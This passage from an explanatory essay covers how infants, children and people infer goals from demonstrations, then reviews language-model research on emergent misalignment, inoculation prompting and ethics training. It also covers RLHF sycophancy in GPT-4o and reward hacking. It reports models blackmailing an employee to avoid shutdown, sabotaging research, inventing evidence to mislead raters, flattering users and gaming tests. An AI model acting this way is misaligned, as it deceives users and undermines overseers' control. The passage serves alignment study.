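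A week later, the infants had a turn with the lamp. Nine of the 13 who had seen her hands free used their heads, compared with three of the 14 who had seen her hands occupied. (The paper prints these shares as 75% and 27%, but its own counts give 69% and 21%.)

Gergely and colleagues think the infants assumed that the adult had acted sensibly. If her hands were full, she used her head because she had to, and an infant with free hands can ignore that detail. If her hands were free, she may have had a reason to prefer her head. Most of the infants who copied her had already lit the lamp by hand, so they didn't simply believe that hands wouldn't work. Gergely and colleagues suggest that they may have been trying to find out why she used her head, or reminding her of what she had done. Of the 11 infants who saw her with her hands full and didn't copy her, six pointed at her, often smiling or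 giggling, so they probably remembered what she had done.

Bekkering later helped develop a simpler explanation, in which infants copy an action when the adult's posture matches one they can adopt. Infants leaning towards a lamp need to support themselves with their hands on the table, which is where the adult with free hands had hers. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* describes a test in which the adult rested each hand on a ball on the table. Although her hands were occupied, infants copied her most in this condition and the one with free hands. In *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012) reply that such results have other explanations.

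The blanket may also have been a distraction. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* reports a successful replication, in which 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. But when the researchers first let infants get used to seeing the adult with her hands occupied, 11 of 15 copied her. Her hands were still occupied, so an infant reasoning about what she could do should have ignored the head touch. When the researchers added a distraction while her hands were free, 8 of 15 copied her, but this drop is too small to mean much in groups of this size.

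Infants also don't always copy an odd action that an adult has freely chosen. In *Human Toddlers’ Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors Provide No Evidence*, infants of about the same age watched an adult hit a cup with her elbow while her hands were free, but they hit it with their hands. The original difference in copying between free and occupied hands therefore seems to be real, but it is weak evidence that 14-month-olds reason about an adult's choices.

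### Working backwards from a route

There is better evidence that adults reason this way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people understand an action by imagining how a sensible person would pursue each possible goal, then asking which goal best explains what they saw. They call this *inverse planning*. It applies the idea behind inverse reinforcement learning to human judgement, using Bayes' rule:

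P(goal given actions and surroundings) is proportional to P(actions given goal and surroundings) × P(goal given surroundings)

To calculate the probability of the actions, the model assumes that each step carries a penalty and that the agent is Boltzmann-rational, so it usually takes the route with the lowest total penalty. The model also assumes that the agent can see the same walls and openings as the observer, and that its movements have the effects it intends.

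Suppose an agent whose goal is either A or B walks around a wall that has a gap. For an agent going to B, the route through the gap takes 8 units of effort and the route around the wall takes 11. For an agent going to A, the gap takes 11 and the way around takes 10. If β is 1 and the agent chooses between these two routes, it goes around with a probability of about 0.05 if it wants B and 0.73 if it wants A. Seeing it go around therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by about 15. If the wall had no gap, the agent would have to go around to reach either goal, so the same walk would be no evidence of which one it wanted. The adult holding the blanket is a similar case, because she had no free hand to use.

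Baker and colleagues compared the model with the judgements of 16 adults, who watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. Each animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. The correlation with their average ratings was 0.97 for a version of the model in which the dot occasionally changes its goal, and 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal.

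A much simpler rule, that the dot wants whatever it last moved towards, scored 0.96. The rule and the planning model differed mainly where the latest moves fitted two goals equally well. In one such case, the dot had gone around the wall when it could have taken the gap. People rated goal A, which explained this detour, nearly twice as likely as goal B. The planning model also favoured A, but the simple rule rated the two goals almost equally.

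Another of their experiments tested whether people could use an inferred goal to predict behaviour in a new situation. The 23 participants saw a dot make up to four trips to the same destination, then judged which route it would take from a new starting point. If it had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through one spot, they expected it to do so again. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.96 with a model that allowed for a stop along the way, but only 0.54 with the simple rule and the model with changing goals. Trips from different starting points help show whether the dot passed through the spot on purpose, because only a dot whose goal includes the spot will make a long detour to reach it.

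The researchers gave the model the maze, the costs and the form that goals could take. They also told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, so nobody had to work out whether the dots had goals. These premises serve as the normative assumptions that observation alone can't supply. The experiments also measure how well the model matches human judgements, not how often those judgements are correct. People can judge wrongly if they assume that every detour has a purpose, because they will sometimes see a purpose where there is none.

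### Copying steps that do nothing

Children make a similar mistake when they copy steps that visibly achieve nothing, which psychologists call *overimitation*. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and 3- to 4-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box with a tool. Only some of the demonstrated steps helped. The New York Times (2005) describes a black box with a bolt across the top and a door on one side. Behind the door, a tube held the food.

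With an opaque box, chimpanzees and children often copied everything. When a transparent box showed that some steps had nothing to do with the reward, the chimpanzees dropped those steps but the children kept them. Similarly, in *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005), chimpanzees mainly reproduced the results of a demonstration, while children often reproduced the actions.

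One explanation is that children misunderstand how the box works. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argue that children who see an adult perform a step come to believe that the step helps make the object work. In their experiments, children often kept copying useless steps under time pressure and even after a direct warning. The adult's choice of tools may encourage this mistake. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites an experiment in which children copied a useless step less often when the adult used a different tool for the useful step.

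People don't seem to grow out of overimitation as they learn how objects work, which suggests that mistaken beliefs aren't the whole explanation. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) tested 94 children aged 5 to 8 with familiar objects and found that the older children copied useless steps more than the younger ones. Adults copy them even more faithfully than preschool children, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans*.

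Children may instead see the whole sequence as a social convention. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) explain that, on this view, a child assumes that everyone ought to perform the task this way and that leaving out a step is a mistake. Similarly, people blow out the candles on a cake before cutting it, even though they know the cutting doesn't require it. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees* also suggests that children's greater sensitivity to conventions may explain why they differed from the chimpanzees.

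Another social explanation is affiliation, in which children copy people because they want to be like them or get along with them. Marsh and colleagues found that older children copied more from a live demonstrator than from a video, which fits this account. But they also copied more when the demonstrator made no eye contact, which is harder to explain as an attempt to bond.

*Social Learning in the Real-World* (Whiten, Allan and colleagues, 2016) reports a study at Edinburgh Zoo in which a researcher posing as a visitor opened a puzzle box, using some useless steps, as other visitors approached. Most of the children and most of the adults copied every useless step, even though nobody taught them or pressured them to copy and they didn't know they were in an experiment. A wish to please the demonstrator is unlikely to explain this copying either.

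These explanations can all be true of different children or tasks, and they have different implications for whether copying is an error. A child who repeats the useless steps has mistaken a surface feature for part of the goal if the demonstrator only wanted the reward. But the demonstrator may have been showing how their group does things, in which case the steps were part of the goal and a chimpanzee that skips them has misunderstood the demonstration.

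### When it makes sense to copy everything

A child who cares only about the reward can still have good reason to copy a step that looks useless, if the demonstrator is a good teacher. Suppose an adult taps a transparent box before opening it, and the child initially thinks there is only a 1% chance that tapping matters. Suppose also that a good teacher always includes a necessary step but includes a useless one only 10% of the time. Seeing the tap then multiplies the odds that it matters by 10, which raises the probability to about 9%. If tapping takes 1 second and leaving out a necessary step wastes 20 seconds, tapping is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 5%, so the child should tap.

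If the demonstrator fidgets, and so includes useless movements half the time, seeing the tap only doubles the odds that it is necessary. The probability is then about 2%, so the child should skip the tap. As in the pragmatic reading of a written reward, how much the child learns from the tap depends on how carefully the demonstrator chose what to show. Keupp and colleagues also describe another account, in which children copy everything at first and drop the unnecessary steps later. This would be a good strategy in a world full of tools whose workings a child can't see.

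A learner with suitable assumptions about people can infer an intention from very few examples, even if the demonstrator fails every time. But trusting the demonstrator can also lead it to copy steps that serve no purpose. Children and chimpanzees learned different things from the same puzzle-box demonstration, and an artificial learner might differ from both, depending on its design and training.

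## Experiments on language models: showing behaviour and giving reasons

Language models are trained on many explanations of why people act as they do, so researchers can keep the demonstrated behaviour the same, change the apparent reason for it, and see whether the model then behaves differently in new situations. This would make no sense with a simulated mouse. Most of the experiments on language models use *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

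### The same code with two explanations

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant helping users with programming. In every example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for, and gave no warning. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, list praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the results. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a coding model from the Qwen family.

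Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Neither control set produced broad misbehaviour on the standard test questions. Since the second set used the same flawed code as the original, the code alone can't explain the difference.

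Their explanation was that a legitimate request accounts for the code without malice on the assistant's part. Suppose a malicious assistant slips a flaw into its code 90% of the time, and a well-meaning one does so by accident 5% of the time. Each unrequested flaw then multiplies the odds of malice by 18. If the user asks for flawed code, both assistants will usually supply it, so the odds hardly change. The fine-tuning results followed the same pattern, although fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation. Similarly, the adult's full hands explained why she switched on a lamp with her head.

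A network trained from random weights could have learned to write flawed code, but it would have had no concept of a malicious assistant to generalise to. Broad training on human writing gives a model more possible explanations for its training examples, and some of them are worse than the surface feature a simpler learner would have picked up.

### What the educational purpose left behind

The standard test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. Another model scores each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and an answer below 50 counts as misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven copies of GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, on the educational set and then asked them these questions. Almost none of the answers were misaligned.

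The researchers then rewrote the questions to resemble the training requests, adding a remark about preparing materials for a class and a note that the purpose was legitimate. The average rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. One answer to a question about gender roles was that women belong in the kitchen. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds of question, so the classroom wording alone did not cause the problem. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

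Giving a purpose therefore reduced the spread of misbehaviour. But in GPT-4.1, mentioning a class, the users' reason for wanting insecure code, became a cue for some of the remaining bad answers to unrelated questions.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) present a more general version of the educational control. They add to the training examples a short instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when they test the model. They call this *inoculation prompting*.

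In a simple demonstration, researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on answers to maths problems that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When the training examples included an instruction to respond in Spanish, the model learned the capitals but mostly not the Spanish. On new questions, 75% of its answers were in capitalised English when the prompt included a request to be concise, and 35% were without that request. When the training instruction asked for capitals instead, at least 96% of the answers were in Spanish with normal capitalisation, with or without the request to be concise.

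In the training examples, Spanish and capitalisation always occurred together, like neat stacks and findable papers in the desk photographs, so no example showed one without the other. The instruction distinguished the two without any new examples, because the model had already learned what "Spanish" meant.

Tan and colleagues then applied the method to emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on three narrow sets of examples: insecure code, tricks for scoring well on a task without doing it properly, and unusual tastes in art and music. Even the harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, caused some broad misbehaviour. For all three sets, adding an instruction describing the assistant as malicious and evil greatly reduced the misbehaviour on the standard questions. The models still learned the narrow habits, and those trained on insecure code still wrote it when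 the instruction was absent.

The wording of the instruction mattered. On the insecure code, a detailed instruction saying that the assistant's code often had a subtle error also worked. A similar placebo that said only that users often asked for code did not work, and neither did a meaningless string of characters. These controls show that adding just any text to the start of the examples would not have had the same effect.

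Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently in *Inoculation Prompting*. In one of their four settings, they changed the training prompts to ask for code that would pass the supplied tests but fail on other inputs. Their models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and still learned most of the intended ability. Instructions that were better at producing the behaviour before training were also better at preventing the model from learning it.

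### Why an instruction can limit what a model learns

Tan and colleagues think an instruction works by making the demonstrated behaviour less surprising to the model. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to make the example answers more probable. In a simple version, the push towards an answer is proportional to one minus the probability that the model already gives it. If a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time, the push is 0.99. If an instruction to speak Spanish has already raised that probability to 95%, the push is only 0.05, about a twentieth as strong. Training then puts much less pressure on the model to change how it speaks in general.

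Researchers tested this account by first teaching a model two invented facts, that it speaks German when an instruction calls it Alice and Spanish when an instruction calls it Bob. They then trained it on more German answers, either as Alice or as an ordinary helpful assistant. The model still spoke Spanish as Bob after the training as Alice, but switched to German as Bob after the training as an ordinary assistant. In a model that had skipped the first stage, training under the name "Alice" did not prevent this switch. The effect of an instruction can therefore depend on what earlier training has taught the model to associate with it. In a similar test with capital letters and Spanish, however, the name "Alice" had a weaker effect than a direct instruction to use capitals.

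Another experiment makes it harder to see the method as giving the model a reason. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers that another copy of the model had generated while instructed to love owls. The trained model named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%, though the lists never mentioned owls. Adding an instruction to love owls during training prevented the increase, but so did an instruction to *hate* owls. An instruction to love birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than what the instruction said about owls.

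In the educational control, the teacher has a good reason to ask for flawed examples, and a well-meaning assistant can share it. The instruction "You are evil" explains the behaviour without justifying it. Both reduced the broad misbehaviour, so a model can avoid it without learning a good reason for what it does.

### When familiar wording brings the behaviour back

Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation can itself tie misaligned behaviour to a surface feature of the prompt. They trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction to be evil, then tested them with harmless instructions, such as one to be truthful. The copies gave misaligned answers, while the original GPT-4.1 and copies trained on secure code did not under the same instructions.

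The researchers saw a more extreme case with a set of 90 innocent-looking questions whose answers all matched Adolf Hitler's biography. After ordinary training on this set, GPT-4.1 claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used a distinctive format from the training data. The researchers then trained ten more copies with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten made the claim at most 1% of the time. When tested with it, the copies where the method had otherwise worked made the claim close to 100% of the time. Even an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters sometimes led to the claim. Results varied widely between copies, and another inoculating instruction caused far fewer of these problems.

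Training a model on its own answers reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 answer trivia questions wrongly on request, then trained it on those answers with the request still in place. When they later repeated that request before the standard questions, 11.6% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. After GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, harmless variations of the request caused no misalignment.

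Adding good examples can hide a problem in the same way. When insecure code made up 20% of GPT-4o's training examples and ordinary helpful conversation made up the rest, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 22.3% when the researchers told the model to put its answers in a format used for code. But in a separate test, training a model on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations reduced the rate to 0.41% with the code format, and lower still without it.

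A model that behaves well in conversation and badly around code fits both the conversation examples and the code examples, so training on the conversations doesn't push it to drop the bad behaviour. Unlike the robot arm that followed the camera, these language models learned a rule with an exception.

### Examples of good behaviour, with and without ethical reasoning

Developers can also try to make good behaviour carry over to new situations by giving the model reasons for it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model. In the tests, the model acts as an agent with a strong goal and discovers an unethical way to achieve it. In one, it learns from a company's emails that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail the employee to stay in operation. In the others, it could sabotage research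 or frame somebody for a crime.

On average, the model took the unethical option in 22% of the tests. The researchers wrote thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on answers in which it had declined to misbehave. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then collected new answers to the same dilemmas, with an added instruction to think about matters such as honesty, uncertainty and the role of AI in society. They removed the instruction before training, so the model saw only the dilemma and the answer. The new answers were also refusals to misbehave, but usually included more discussion of ethics. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

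In the most efficient training set, the user rather than the AI faced an ethical problem and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a considered answer. One user, who ran security for a power grid, wanted to let automated defences act more often without human approval. The assistant discussed the risks, suggested some safeguards and left the decision to the people responsible. The table shows the results in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words.

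| Training examples | Size of the training set | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional examples | None | 22% |
| AI declines in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| AI declines with fuller ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with fuller ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| AI advises users on their dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

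The advice also did better on separate automated audits for many kinds of misbehaviour. This is stronger evidence than the 1% rate, because a model can learn to recognise blackmail tests without becoming more trustworthy elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues report roughly this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained on dilemmas like those in the tests. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations very different from those in its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

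### Was it the reasons?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrating good behaviour alone. But their answers with fuller reasoning were probably also better written, and they reflected the values in the added instructions, including honesty and deference to human decisions. The plainer answers also included some reasoning, so the experiment compared more and better reasoning with less of it. In a published example of a plainer answer, an AI that assesses damaged boats refuses to sabotage a competitor because doing so "would compromise my integrity".

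The advice set has the same problem. In the last step of its preparation, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, a document that sets out how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of tests instead of about 1%. So it wasn't enough to have a capable model write the answers with relevant instructions. But the rewriting could have improved the advice, the reasons and the prose together, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

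The account of surprise suggests another explanation. The plain examples were answers the model had given without special instructions, and it already declined in 78% of the tests, so training on them may have changed it very little. The fuller answers came from a model with extra instructions, and training on them without those instructions taught the model to answer that way by default. This is the reverse of inoculation, which keeps the instruction in during training so that the model doesn't need to change. Consistent with this explanation, Kutasov and colleagues mention that misbehaviour fell further when they told the model to stop at nothing, then trained it on well-behaved answers with that instruction still in place.

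A cleaner experiment would use answers with the same decisions, length and quality of writing, and change only the reasons. Some answers could give relevant reasons and others irrelevant ones, like the placebo instruction about coding. It would also help if the model assigned similar probabilities to both sets of answers before training. Until somebody runs such a test, the results are good evidence that training on thoughtful answers helps, but weaker evidence that the reasons in them made the difference.

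### Teaching reasons through documents

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behaved well. The stories could explain why a character acted as it did by describing its thoughts. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a model with only basic conversational training, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later training that rewarded harmless behaviour.

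In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI researchers got less encouraging results with similar documents. They trained one model on 230,000 documents in which AI systems chose well and another on 230,000 in which AI systems chose badly. The documents also explained why each system had avoided the alternative. The researchers then trained both models, and a third that had seen neither set, on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

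On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the model trained on documents about good choices did best and the one trained on documents about bad choices did worst. On more realistic conversations, these two models did about equally well on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set. On tasks where the models worked as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. The researchers suggest that training on any documents about AI safety may have mattered more than how the systems in those documents behaved.

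Kutasov and colleagues compared a model trained on good stories with one trained without them. They didn't compare it with a model trained on equally vivid stories about bad behaviour, which leaves a gap in their evidence. Even so, the OpenAI results don't refute theirs, because the experiments differed. OpenAI used fictional scenarios about AI systems in general and left out safety training to measure the effect of the documents alone. The Anthropic documents described how Claude in particular should behave, and the later training rewarded that behaviour.

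Training on documents can also fail to change what a model infers from a behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to use documents to break a model's association between exploiting flaws in a task's scoring and being a bad AI in general. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment in a model that learned to exploit the scoring. Training on them also produced higher misalignment scores than the baseline, even when ordinary text made up 90% or 99% of the mixture. An explanation placed next to each example, as in inoculation, may be easier for a model to use than one from an earlier stage of training.

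### When later rewards contradict the reasons

Giving a model a reason for its rules can change what it learns from examples but may not protect it from later training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught a small OpenAI model the same five rules in three ways. One version of the training gave no reason for the rules, another gave the reason that the model's constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from one about supporting America. The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules, which meant either answering harmful requests written as maths problems or cheating on programming tasks.

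The models came to break the rules whichever reason they had learned, and the reason made little difference to their behaviour before or after they did so. The models that had learned the rules often argued that a rule didn't cover the request. The paper's title comes from one such argument, about a home-made knife. These models still knew their rules but no longer followed them, much as a machine can understand an intention without pursuing it.

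This is a hard test, because the later rewards are also examples, and they consistently favour the wrong goal. The version with a deeper reason also used a strange one, telling the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust in American systems. A reason that people would actually give for avoiding harm might better test whether good reasons help. The study used one model of modest size and taught it each set of rules only once, so it can't rule out a smaller benefit. Khursheed and colleagues also cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which explaining the values behind rules made a model less likely to reinterpret them, but that experiment didn't later reward the model for breaking the rules.

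Other evidence about later training is mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites cases in which the effects of training on documents survived and others in which they weakened once a model came under pressure. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic also published "Teaching Claude Why", so the method that succeeded with ethical advice is probably better seen as one promising approach than as a solution to the general problem.

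### Testing on requirements left out of training

Developers usually check for poor generalisation by testing a model on examples they left out of training. If those examples come from the same source and are scored the same way, they can share the training data's flaw, as the held-back tank pictures did in the story. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes leaving out whole requirements as well.

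Each requirement, called a *proxy*, consists of a way to measure errors, a range of situations and the highest acceptable average error. For a self-driving car, one proxy might measure how closely the car imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another how often it hits something in dangerous situations. Developers would train the car on some proxies and test whether it also satisfies others it wasn't trained on.

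Separate limits stop a strength in one area from hiding a weakness in another. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 situations on the road are dangerous, and two cars have these average errors:

| Car | Ordinary roads | Dangerous situations | All situations together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.101 |
| B | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.110 |

Car A has the lower overall error because dangerous situations are so rare. If the error limits are 0.15 on ordinary roads and 0.20 in dangerous situations, B meets both, but A fails the one for dangerous situations. A can't make up for that by driving even more smoothly on an empty road.

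Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how many new requirements are enough to measure the problem. For each requirement, they take the amount by which a system's average error exceeds the limit and square it, or score 0 if the system is within the limit. The *misalignment gap* is the average score over the whole population of requirements minus the average over those used in training. With errors and limits between 0 and 1, developers can estimate the gap to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, by drawing this many new requirements:

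8 × ln(4/δ) ÷ ε²

Estimating the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take 3,506 new requirements. The simplest method uses ten examples for each new requirement and an equal total from the training requirements, about 70,000 in all. The guarantee applies to any system, however its developers built or trained it. But a small gap doesn't show that a system is safe, because a system that fails the training and new requirements equally badly also has a small gap.

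A rougher check needs far fewer requirements. A system that would fail 6% of all the requirements has less than a 5% chance of passing 50 drawn at random. So passing all 50 is fairly good evidence that a system would fail fewer than 6%, provided that the developers can accurately judge whether it meets each one. But if they adjust the training in response to the results and test again on the same 50, those requirements have become part of the training process and no longer provide this evidence.

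"Teaching Claude Why" also tested models on held-out requirements, on a small scale. The blackmail tests were a held-out requirement for the model trained to give advice, but much less so for the model trained on dilemmas similar to those in the tests, so the audits were a fairer comparison. Questions in a code format served the same purpose for GPT-4o, because its good answers to the standard questions did not show how it would respond to the code format.

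In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used held-out tests to check fixes that AI agents had devised. The agents tried to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, and tuned their methods on several public tests at once. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used for tuning and in longer simulated conversations. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

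Researchers had already named all ten of these failures and learned to measure them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's guarantee likewise covers only the population of requirements that developers draw from, and they leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people want.

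## Evidence from released AI systems trained on human approval

Developers train released language models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers, so these models show what can happen when the proxy reward is human approval. But outsiders rarely know exactly how a company trained a model. Unlike researchers working with a simulated maze, they also have no true reward to compare the model's behaviour with.

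### How ratings become a reward

The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

A rater sees an answer, but not what will happen to someone who relies on it. Someone comparing two answers to a tax question can tell at once which is longer, tidier and more confident, but might need an hour to find out which is right. Correct answers are usually well organised too, because careful writers tend to manage both, so a reward model can predict many of the raters' choices from surface features alone.

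Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes the resulting reward with a simple formula:

*r* = α*q* + (1 − α)*s*

Here *q* is the probability that an answer is acceptable for its real purpose, *s* is the strength of a surface feature the reward model also rewards, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on quality.

Suppose α is 0.6 and a model can give two answers to a question. The plain answer is probably right, with a *q* of 0.9 and an *s* of 0.2, so its reward is 0.62. The polished answer is probably wrong, with a *q* of 0.4 and an *s* of 1, but its reward is 0.64. Before RLHF, the model gives the plain answer 98% of the time.

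Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If λ is the strength of this penalty, the best policy gives each answer with a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(*r*/λ)

A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. With λ at 0.1, the model gives the polished answer 2.4% of the time, hardly more than before. This rises to 53% at 0.005 and 99.8% at 0.002, so under strong optimisation the model gives the worse answer almost every time. If α were above about 0.62, the plain answer would have the higher reward, and strong optimisation would lead the model to give that answer instead.

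These numbers come from an example by Gans, which also includes a third, mediocre answer with a *q* of 0.6 and a reward of 0.48. The original model gives the plain and mediocre answers each 49% of the time.

| Optimisation | Plain answer | Mediocre answer | Polished answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
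| λ = 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| λ = 0.002 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The reward keeps rising with more optimisation, but the quality rises and then falls. Mild optimisation helps because it mostly replaces mediocre answers with plain ones. A developer who tested only the mildly optimised model would see a real improvement and no sign that further optimisation would lower quality.

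Gans recommends leaving the original model alone where possible and choosing among its answers afterwards, because users want different things and their wishes change. This keeps more options open but still requires a good way to choose. If a system drew 100 answers from the original model and picked the one with the highest reward, it would have an 87% chance of drawing the polished answer at least once, and would then pick it.

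### The features that reward models favour

A reward model may favour a surface feature because the raters do, or because it exaggerates a weak pattern in their choices. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared people's judgements of answers with those of models. They looked at five features: length, structure such as lists, jargon, vagueness, and *sycophancy*, which means flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts. For each feature, they made pairs of answers in which one had much more of it than the other.

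The models preferred the exaggerated answer more than 60% of the time, and their preferences conflicted with people's in about 40% of cases. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) but positively with the choices of a strong reward model (+0.36). More careful rating would not fully correct this kind of error, because part of it arises when the reward model learns from raters' choices.

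The researchers then trained the models on extra pairs in which the answer with more of the feature was the worse one. These separating examples reduced the average gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated answers from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. But the overall conflict with human preferences fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%. The method also needs somebody to name each feature first, so it can't correct for one that nobody has noticed.

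### Does approval teach models to be convincing?

If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, RLHF might make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people a few minutes to judge whether each answer or program was correct.

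After RLHF, people approved more of the models' answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programs. Although nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, they invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try.

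Researchers who later reviewed the experiment's code reported serious bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to this outcome. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. The result is therefore weak evidence about what RLHF usually produces. The danger doesn't depend on this experiment, since Friedl and colleagues proved that a system has to reproduce its evaluator's learnable mistakes to earn the highest possible reward. Only better experiments can show how often ordinary raters make such mistakes and how strongly ordinary training exploits them.

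### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case of training on human approval going wrong in a released system is OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

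In a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a fuller account, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including new ways to use memory, fresher data, and a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Together, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, they weakened the "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

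Gans's formula suggests how a useful signal could do this. Suppose the existing reward puts a weight of 0.7 on quality, and the new one, based on users' immediate reactions, puts a weight of 0.4 on it. Averaging the two gives 0.55. In the example with the plain and polished answers, this lowers α from above the threshold of 0.62 to below it, so the polished answer now has the higher reward. Thumbs ratings still carry information about quality, and a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the ratings also reward pleasing the user, and they now make up a large share of the total reward.

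OpenAI had some warning. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", though nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare their reactions. Users reacted well, and OpenAI released the model. These tests measured much the same approval as the new reward did, so they had little chance of exposing the reward's flaw. The testers' unease was better evidence because they were assessing something other than user approval.

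This failure differs from the one in CoinRun, where the reward was correct and the agent learned a stand-in for it. GPT-4o's reward partly measured what pleased people, so the model may have learned exactly what training rewarded. Its behaviour doesn't show whether it could have recognised that its users would be better off without the flattery.

### Coding agents that pass the test without doing the task

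Many language models now work as coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision. Their training often uses automated tests instead of human raters. A program can pass the tests without doing what the user wanted, for example by returning the expected answers from a stored list. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

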